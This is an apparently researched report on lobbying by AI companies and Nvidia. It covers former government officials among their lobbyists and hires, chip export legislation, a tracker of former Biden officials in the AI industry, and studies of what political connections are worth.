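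The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarized an MIT Technology Review interview. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Nvidia thinks it can meet the requirements, it may still oppose them.

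The Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department several ways to verify a chip's location, including inspections, statements by companies, and signals from the chip itself, which are the strictest option. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a blog post by a writer with no legal background, compares the bill's original text with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The newer version has longer deadlines, including up to a year for the department to impose the requirement. Rehman assumes industry pressure lengthened them, but the text doesn't show who asked for the change.

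Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, is a longtime board member of the trade association and helped direct its lobbying to preserve chip sales to China, an effort that cost nearly $10.5 million, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026). The association files its own lobbying reports, so its lobbyists don't appear on Nvidia's.

### Nvidia's outside firms

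Nvidia hired at least two outside firms in August 2025. Its lobbying spending rose from $620,000 in the second quarter of that year to $1.9 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The two firms' fees account for little of the increase. The Vogel Group reported $40,000 from Nvidia for the third quarter, and BGR Government Affairs reported $120,000 for the fourth.

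All five lobbyists on BGR's fourth-quarter report, in the U.S. Senate's lobbying database (2026), have covered positions:

- Dan Greenwood was senior director for legislative affairs at the National Security Council and a deputy assistant to the president. Greenwood had also run the Marine Corps' liaison office in the House.
- Joseph Lai was a special assistant to the president for legislative affairs and legislative director to Senator Roger Wicker.
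- Erskine Wells was Wicker's deputy chief of staff and chief of staff to Representative Steven Palazzo.
- Steven Pfrang was chief of staff to Representative Darin LaHood.
- Justin Rzepka was an aide to Senator John Ensign.

The two former Wicker aides may be the most useful of these connections, because Wicker chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, which writes the Senate's defense bill. But BGR's report covers only trade in chips and AI and doesn't mention the defense bill. The chip measures were added to the Senate's version seven months later.

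The Vogel Group registered six lobbyists for Nvidia, three of whom listed past covered positions. Kathryn Hendrickson was deputy chief of staff and director of congressional affairs at the Office of the US Trade Representative, where Barber also worked. She also worked at the White House and was chief of staff of the Energy Department's renewable energy office. Alex Vogel was chief counsel to Senate Majority Leader Bill Frist, and Stephen Borg was chief of staff to Representative Timothy V. Johnson. The covered-position field is blank for Ali Khimji, Ariel Gonzalez and Nikhil Dhingra. Of these three entries, only Dhingra's is doubtful.

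Vogel registered to lobby on trade and the computer industry, but its report for the third quarter of 2025, also in the U.S. Senate database (2025), lists only defense. The description of that work closely matches the defense entry in Nvidia's own reports and refers to legislation in the first quarter of 2025, before Nvidia had hired the firm. Someone probably copied the description from an older report, so it is weak evidence of what Vogel's lobbyists did.

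A third firm, Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck, registered ten lobbyists for Nvidia on computer and trade issues, according to Legis1. They include:

- Nadeam Elshami, former chief of staff to the House Democratic leader
- John Reising, former deputy chief of staff to the House Republican majority leader
- Alice Lugo, former chief counsel to Senator Bob Menendez
- Edward Randall Royce, whom Legis1 presumes to be the former representative who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee

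The full name matches the former chair's. Legis1's profile names only these four, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the whole team has held covered positions.

BGR began working for Nvidia on August 14, 2025, more than a year before Ewan Scott's article *Nvidia (NASDAQ: NVDA) Builds Lobbying Army* (2026) presented BGR and Brownstein as part of a rapid response to congressional scrutiny. Scott also wrote that Nvidia had picked firms with deep Democratic ties, but every member of Congress in the job histories of BGR's lobbyists is a Republican. Elshami and Lugo fit the description better, and their connections may become more valuable when Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

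Nvidia also used former aides as lobbyists before this expansion. ProPublica's *Lobbying by NVIDIA Corporation* lists four lobbyists on an older engagement on trade and national security, all of whom had held covered positions. Two of them, Tim Molino and Sean Richardson, had worked for Klobuchar, as had Rico-Johnson.

### The hire of Bruce Andrews

Bruce Andrews, the most senior former government official at Nvidia, joined in June 2026. The company hired him to head government affairs in Washington, according to Cherney in *Nvidia hires veteran lobbyist Bruce Andrews to head government affairs*. Andrews is chief external affairs officer and reports to Teter, Chowdhry reported.

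Andrews was deputy secretary of commerce from 2014 to 2017 and had earlier been the secretary's chief of staff and the general counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee (CSIS's *Bruce Andrews*, a think tank's biography). The Commerce Department now decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China, but Andrews left about five years before it issued the 2022 chip controls. Andrews has more recent experience of export rules from Intel, as head of government affairs from 2021 to January 2025. The job included supervising the company's export control and trade compliance staff, according to LexBlog's *Bruce Andrews*.

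Nvidia did not list Andrews as a lobbyist in its second-quarter report. That quarter ended less than three weeks after the hire became public, so the omission is weak evidence about Andrews's role. The report for July through September is the first to cover a full quarter of Andrews's time at Nvidia, so it is the one to check for a registration. But the head of a lobbying team may not meet the time and contact tests for registering.

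If Nvidia lists Andrews as a lobbyist, it will have to disclose the deputy secretary job, which falls within the twenty-year limit. Any cooling-off period that began in 2017 ended long ago, so Andrews may lobby the Commerce Department except on matters that the permanent ban covers.

### Comparison with the AI labs and other chipmakers

Former officials make up a slightly smaller share of Nvidia's lobbyists than of the AI labs'. Nvidia has 16 lobbyists in-house and at BGR and Vogel, and 12 of them (75 percent) have held covered positions, compared with 43 of 51 (84 percent) for OpenAI, Anthropic and Scale AI combined. The gap would close if two more of Nvidia's 16 had held such positions.

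The in-house teams differ more in the kinds of agencies their members came from. Three of Nvidia's five lobbyists worked for an executive agency that deals with trade or security: Barber at the Trade Representative's office, Isakowitz at the Treasury and Shahoulian at Homeland Security. Of the 14 in-house lobbyists at the three AI companies, only Justin Maturo of Anthropic clearly did, at the Defense Department. Including everyone who worked for any part of the Commerce Department raises the counts to four of five and two of 14.

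This supports the idea that Nvidia draws more of its lobbyists from trade and security agencies, but the categories are loose. Shahoulian's job titles at Homeland Security, for example, don't indicate any work on trade or chips. The difference is also much smaller among outside firms. Of the 11 lobbyists at BGR and Vogel, only Greenwood and Hendrickson held staff jobs at a trade or security agency, and one of Anthropic's firms, Fierce Government Relations, also has a former National Security Council aide.

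Nvidia lobbies more of the executive branch than Anthropic does. In the second quarter of 2026, its in-house team reported contacting the Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Defense departments, the National Security Council, the National Economic Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Anthropic's team reported contacting the White House Office and the Commerce and Treasury departments. Nvidia needs government permission to sell some of its main products abroad, which gives it a reason to talk to more agencies regardless of its lobbyists' previous jobs.

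Other chipmakers may not follow Nvidia's pattern. AMD, which also sells AI chips, spent $1.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, up from $1.1 million in the second, according to Axios. It pays Cornerstone Government Affairs $80,000 a quarter for work that Legis1 links to chip exports to China and the CHIPS Act. Most of Cornerstone's lobbyists for Scale AI had previously held covered positions, but its AMD team may be different.

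Intel and Micron build and run chip factories, while Nvidia and AMD mostly pay other companies to make their chips. Manufacturing subsidies therefore matter more to Intel and Micron, which gives them more reason to hire people who have worked on budgets and industrial policy. Andrews, Barber and Shahoulian all represented Intel in Washington before they joined Nvidia.

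## Hires the filings miss, and what research says connections are worth

Many former officials at AI companies work on policy or deal with the government without appearing on a lobbying form. Some direct the people who lobby, as Bruce Andrews may do at Nvidia. Others sit on boards, handle state legislation or manage work with federal agencies.

Someone who works 40-hour weeks can legally spend 103 hours a quarter on lobbying, including calls to senators, without being listed as a lobbyist, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act's threshold is 20 percent of working time. Testifying to Congress, giving speeches and filing public comments on a proposed rule don't count as lobbying contacts.

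### Senior hires outside the register

Ann O'Leary joined OpenAI as vice president of global policy in January 2026. The job involves leading policy strategy, according to Mount Holyoke College's *Ann M. O’Leary ’93*. *Ann O'Leary, Senior Government and Public Policy Litigation Leader, Joins OpenAI* (2026), from O'Leary's former law firm, Jenner & Block, lists past jobs in the White House, in Congress, at San Francisco's City Hall and as chief of staff to California Governor Gavin Newsom. Even if O'Leary registered as a lobbyist, the job with Newsom would not be a covered position, because the LDA counts only federal posts. The firm gave no dates for the White House and congressional jobs, which may be too old to require disclosure.

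Jessica Schumer oversees OpenAI's policy and partnerships across the Northeast, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*. She was chief of staff of President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers. The council is part of the Executive Office of the President, so OpenAI would have to disclose that job if Schumer became a federal lobbyist. But the Lobbying Disclosure Act doesn't cover lobbying of state governments, which have their own registers.

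State work can still shape national policy. OpenAI is trying to get large states to adopt similar AI rules that would become a standard for the whole country, Axios reported, and has already influenced transparency laws in California and New York.

OpenAI named neither O'Leary nor Schumer in its fourth-quarter 2025 report in the U.S. Senate database, but that report covers a period before either was hired. The company's 2026 reports should show whether they have registered since.

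Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell to its board on February 13, 2026, and did not list him among its in-house lobbyists in the first or second quarter. Liddell was deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term and helped oversee technology, economic and regulatory policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026). Four months before the appointment, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had publicly accused an Anthropic co-founder of "fearmongering."

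A director who knows Trump's circle could help with that sort of dispute. But Liddell had also been chief financial officer of Microsoft, General Motors and International Paper, which would qualify him for many corporate boards. Anthropic cited "judgement and experience" and didn't mention lobbying.

OpenAI has hired more recent Trump officials. Dean Ball, a former senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told Axios in June that he would lead a new team on the company's AI policy and internal governance (*AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*, 2026). In November, OpenAI hired Dan Driscoll, who had resigned as Army secretary two months earlier. His job is to advise the company's public and private partners on using AI for national security, according to Rogelberg (*OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*,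 2026).

Cooling-off rules restrict Driscoll's contacts with his former department for at least a year. OpenAI's description of the job doesn't show whether the "public partners" it mentions include the Pentagon, and nothing in it suggests a breach of those rules.

These rules can push former officials into jobs that don't require registration. Laphonza Butler, who left the Senate in December 2024, became a consultant to OpenAI, according to Fang's *Members of Congress Increasingly Take Jobs as AI Lobbyists*. The two-year ban on lobbying Congress doesn't stop a former senator from advising a company. Former Representative Cheri Bustos, whose shorter ban has ended, is registered to lobby for OpenAI.

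#### Boards, security jobs and trade groups

Some appointments have little obvious connection to lobbying. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who ran the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Paul Christiano, who worked at the Commerce Department's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in September 2026. He also sits on its safety and security committee and is a non-voting observer on the board of OpenAI's business arm, according to the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes former Senator Roy Blunt and David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

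Both companies have also hired people from the intelligence agencies or the FBI to protect themselves from spies. The Next Web's *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (2026), summarizing Financial Times reporting, describes former intelligence staff at Anthropic who watch for risks among its employees. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. A count of former officials that includes such people will overstate how many work on policy.

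Lobbying filings also miss some work for groups that AI companies belong to. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) describe an example in *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. OpenAI and Anthropic are members of the Data Center Coalition, a trade group. The consulting firm of Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, represents the coalition in rule-making at PJM Interconnection, which runs the wholesale electricity market for all or part of 13 states. The commission regulates PJM, and its decisions affect how quickly data centers get power and who pays for it. Because PJM is not a government agency, talking to its staff is not lobbying under the LDA.

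Former Senator Kyrsten Sinema and former Representative Garret Graves co-chair another trade group, the AI Infrastructure Coalition. The group had not appeared in any lobbying disclosure by early 2026, a few months after it started.

### The tracker of former Biden officials

The largest published list of such hires is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). The group searched for senior Biden administration officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. It judged seniority by job title and scope of work, then checked careers against professional biographies and government records. It had found 98 people when it published the tracker on August 3, 2026, and more than 100 a week later.

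The Revolving Door Project also widened its definition slightly that week, adding other investment firms to the venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI startups. The increase may therefore reflect the new category as well as new finds.

The group's newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), gives totals for four employers:

| Employer | People | Where they had worked | Example |
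|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 22 | Commerce, Defense, Justice, Treasury, White House | Katrina Mulligan, formerly at Defense, heads national security partnerships with the government |
| Anthropic | 14 | Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, State, White House | Joel Meyer, formerly at Homeland Security, heads work with federal civilian agencies |
| Meta | 9 | State, White House | Steven Schram, formerly at State, manages a child safety project |
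| Palantir | 3 | Defense and Homeland Security, for the two people named | Thomas Puppi, formerly at Defense, is a senior counselor |

These four companies account for 48 people, less than half of the total. The rest work for other AI developers, chipmakers, defense companies, startups, trade groups, consultancies and investors. The agency figures can't be added together to get the total number of people, because one official may have worked at several agencies.

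Very few of the former executive branch officials at the two AI labs appear to be registered lobbyists. The newsletter names eight former officials at OpenAI and Anthropic, and none is on the in-house reports for the fourth quarter of 2025 (OpenAI) or the second quarter of 2026 (Anthropic). Only two of Anthropic's seven in-house lobbyists, Benjamin Merkel and Justin Maturo, are known to have worked in the executive branch under Biden. So even if the tracker includes both, about 12 of the 14 Anthropic employees it lists are missing from the company's report.

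The other 12 aren't necessarily lobbying out of sight. Meyer, for example, works with the agencies that buy or use Anthropic's models, and some of the others may never speak to an official about policy. The Revolving Door Project itself says cuts to the civil service may have pushed out people who had planned to stay in government.

The tracker doesn't include the Trump officials whom OpenAI hired in 2026, or show how many Biden officials went to banks, law firms or universities. A president has roughly 4,000 political posts to fill, so 100 people could be a small share of those who left. The count is good evidence that AI companies have hired many senior Democrats, but not that they hire more former officials than other industries do.

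Such hires are not always an advantage. Anthropic's recruitment of several former Biden staffers "aggravated" Trump officials working on AI, according to Varnham O'Regan in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*. The company then nearly hired a Republican for its top government relations job, but instead promoted Sarah Heck, who already worked there. The same contacts may be more useful under a future Democratic president, which is the Revolving Door Project's main concern.

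### What clients pay for connections

Economists and political scientists have tried to estimate what connections are worth from what lobbyists earn. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen studied former Senate aides who had become lobbyists. People who get Senate jobs may be more talented to begin with, so instead of comparing the aides with other lobbyists, the economists measured how each aide's lobbying revenue changed when the senator they had worked for left office. The departure ended the connection without changing the lobbyist's skill or knowledge of the Senate.

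Revenue fell by 24 percent on average, or about $182,000 a year for the typical lobbyist. The drop began as soon as the senator left, and it lasted. Revenue had not been falling before then, as it would have if these lobbyists had already been losing business for other reasons. It also dropped in a small group of cases where the senator's exit was unexpected.

The loss was larger when the senator was more senior or sat on more powerful committees. Based on these results, the two former aides to Senator Roger Wicker who lobby for Nvidia at BGR would probably bring in less money if Wicker, who chairs the Armed Services Committee, left the Senate.

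Lobbyists usually have both connections and expertise, so it is hard to tell which one a client is buying. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, tried to separate the two by tracking the issues that lobbyists worked on. They treated a lobbyist as connected to a politician if the lobbyist had donated to that politician's campaigns. When a politician changed committees, connected lobbyists tended to move to the new committee's issues, for instance from health to defense. Someone hired purely for knowledge of health policy would have had little reason to switch.

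The study also found evidence that expertise matters. Some lobbyists specialized in a few issues and had connections to politicians of both parties, which suggests that politicians listen to experts from the other side. But lobbyists earned a more consistent premium for connections than for expertise. Because the study measured connections by donations, it is weaker evidence about former officials than the Senate study is.

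Former congressional aides know many people who still work in Congress, not just their old boss, and those people often decide who gets a meeting. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists and the Value of Congressional Staff Connections* (2018), McCrain used employment histories to measure how many such contacts each new lobbyist had. An increase of one standard deviation in contacts was associated with 18 percent more revenue in the first year of lobbying.

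This could help explain why companies hire aides who have worked in several offices, as Maturo had before joining Anthropic. However, sociable and capable aides may make more contacts and also attract more clients. McCrain's design can't rule that out as well as a study of senators' departures can.

#### What revenue can't show

All three studies measure what clients pay lobbyists. They are good evidence that clients value connections, but a lobbyist's revenue can't show whether those connections caused a bill to pass or fail. A client may pay for early news of a committee's plans, help drafting an amendment or a meeting that changes nobody's mind. Clients may also overestimate what a connection can do.

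Revenue per lobbyist is also an estimate, because researchers have to divide the fee each client pays an outside firm among the people listed. Companies don't disclose what they pay each in-house lobbyist, so this method doesn't work for the labs' own teams. It also doesn't cover people like O'Leary and Liddell, who may have no lobbying revenue at all.

None of the three studies isolates AI clients, and their data come from before the boom in AI lobbying. According to Tanglis and O'Grady, the number of lobbyists working on AI was flat from 2020 to 2022, then rose from 1,332 to 3,570 by 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The studies therefore don't show whether connections are worth more or less in AI lobbying than elsewhere. They could be worth more because the field is new and few members of Congress have settled views, or less because members may be keen to hear from the leading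 AI companies whoever lobbies for them.

### The arguments over hiring former officials

Critics object to the access that former officials can give a company. The Revolving Door Project calls the revolving door "another tool in the AI industry’s toolbox" for getting weak regulation and lucrative contracts. Fang says AI firms are on "an influence-peddling spree." The Senate study supports part of this argument. A former aide's revenue falls by a quarter when the senator leaves, so clients must be paying for more than knowledge. But critics usually also argue that access changes policy, which the study didn't test.

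The other main worry is that officials will go easy on companies that may hire them. Financial News (2026) reported suspicions of this general kind after Christiano's appointment, with critics accusing AI companies of recruiting from government to influence regulation. Revenue after someone leaves government can't test this, but researchers have looked at how officials behave before they leave:

- Shepherd and You (2020), in *Exit Strategy*, studied congressional aides who later became lobbyists. In the aides' last year on the job, their offices gave lobbying firms more access. The members they worked for also sponsored more bills on health and commerce, subjects that matter to many lobbying clients.
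- Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found that patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Those patents also seemed to be of lower quality.
- deHaan and colleagues (2015), in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, found mostly the opposite among lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those who left for firms that defend companies against the agency had generally been tougher in enforcing the law, perhaps to show off their skill.

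The incentive therefore seems to depend on what future employers want. A firm seeking patents benefits from a lenient examiner, while a law firm wants someone who can win cases. AI companies might value either quality, and no comparable study covers the officials who test AI models or decide on chip exports. The date an official joined a company is not evidence that the official did the company favors.

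Companies and the people they hire usually give experience as the reason for hiring them. Driscoll's stated reason, Rogelberg reported, was to help the country and its allies use AI "responsibly, for the people who keep us safe." A more commercial explanation could also be true. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that such hires help OpenAI "strengthen their business in dealing with the government agencies."

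It is hard to dispute that former officials have scarce knowledge. Even the Revolving Door Project calls them "a fountain of knowledge that any AI company would find invaluable." Few people know how a defense bill gets its final text or how an agency writes an export rule, and a company that understands neither may waste officials' time. Bertrand and colleagues found that some experts have ties to both parties, which fits this argument. Their finding on pay suggests that clients buy more than expertise, and that expertise is often not what they pay for most reliably.

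Defenders can also point to low government salaries. A member of Congress earns $174,000 a year, less than the annual revenue the typical lobbyist in the Senate study lost when a single senator left, though the lobbyist's firm keeps some of that revenue. Fewer people might take government jobs if they could not use their experience afterward. The Revolving Door Project replies that well-qualified people can find jobs outside AI and outside government relations. The pay gap explains why people leave, but the Senate study suggests that some of the higher pay is for their connections, which is what critics object to.

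The First Amendment protects the right "to petition the Government for a redress of grievances," and the LDA states that it doesn't interfere with that right. This is a strong argument against banning companies from lobbying, but a weaker one against making particular people wait before they lobby. Federal law already imposes such waits, but in *Miller v. Ziegler* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that Missouri's two-year lobbying ban violated a former state legislator's First Amendment rights. Longer federal bans could face the same challenge, and Congress would need better evidence of harm than a study of lobbyists' revenue to defend them.
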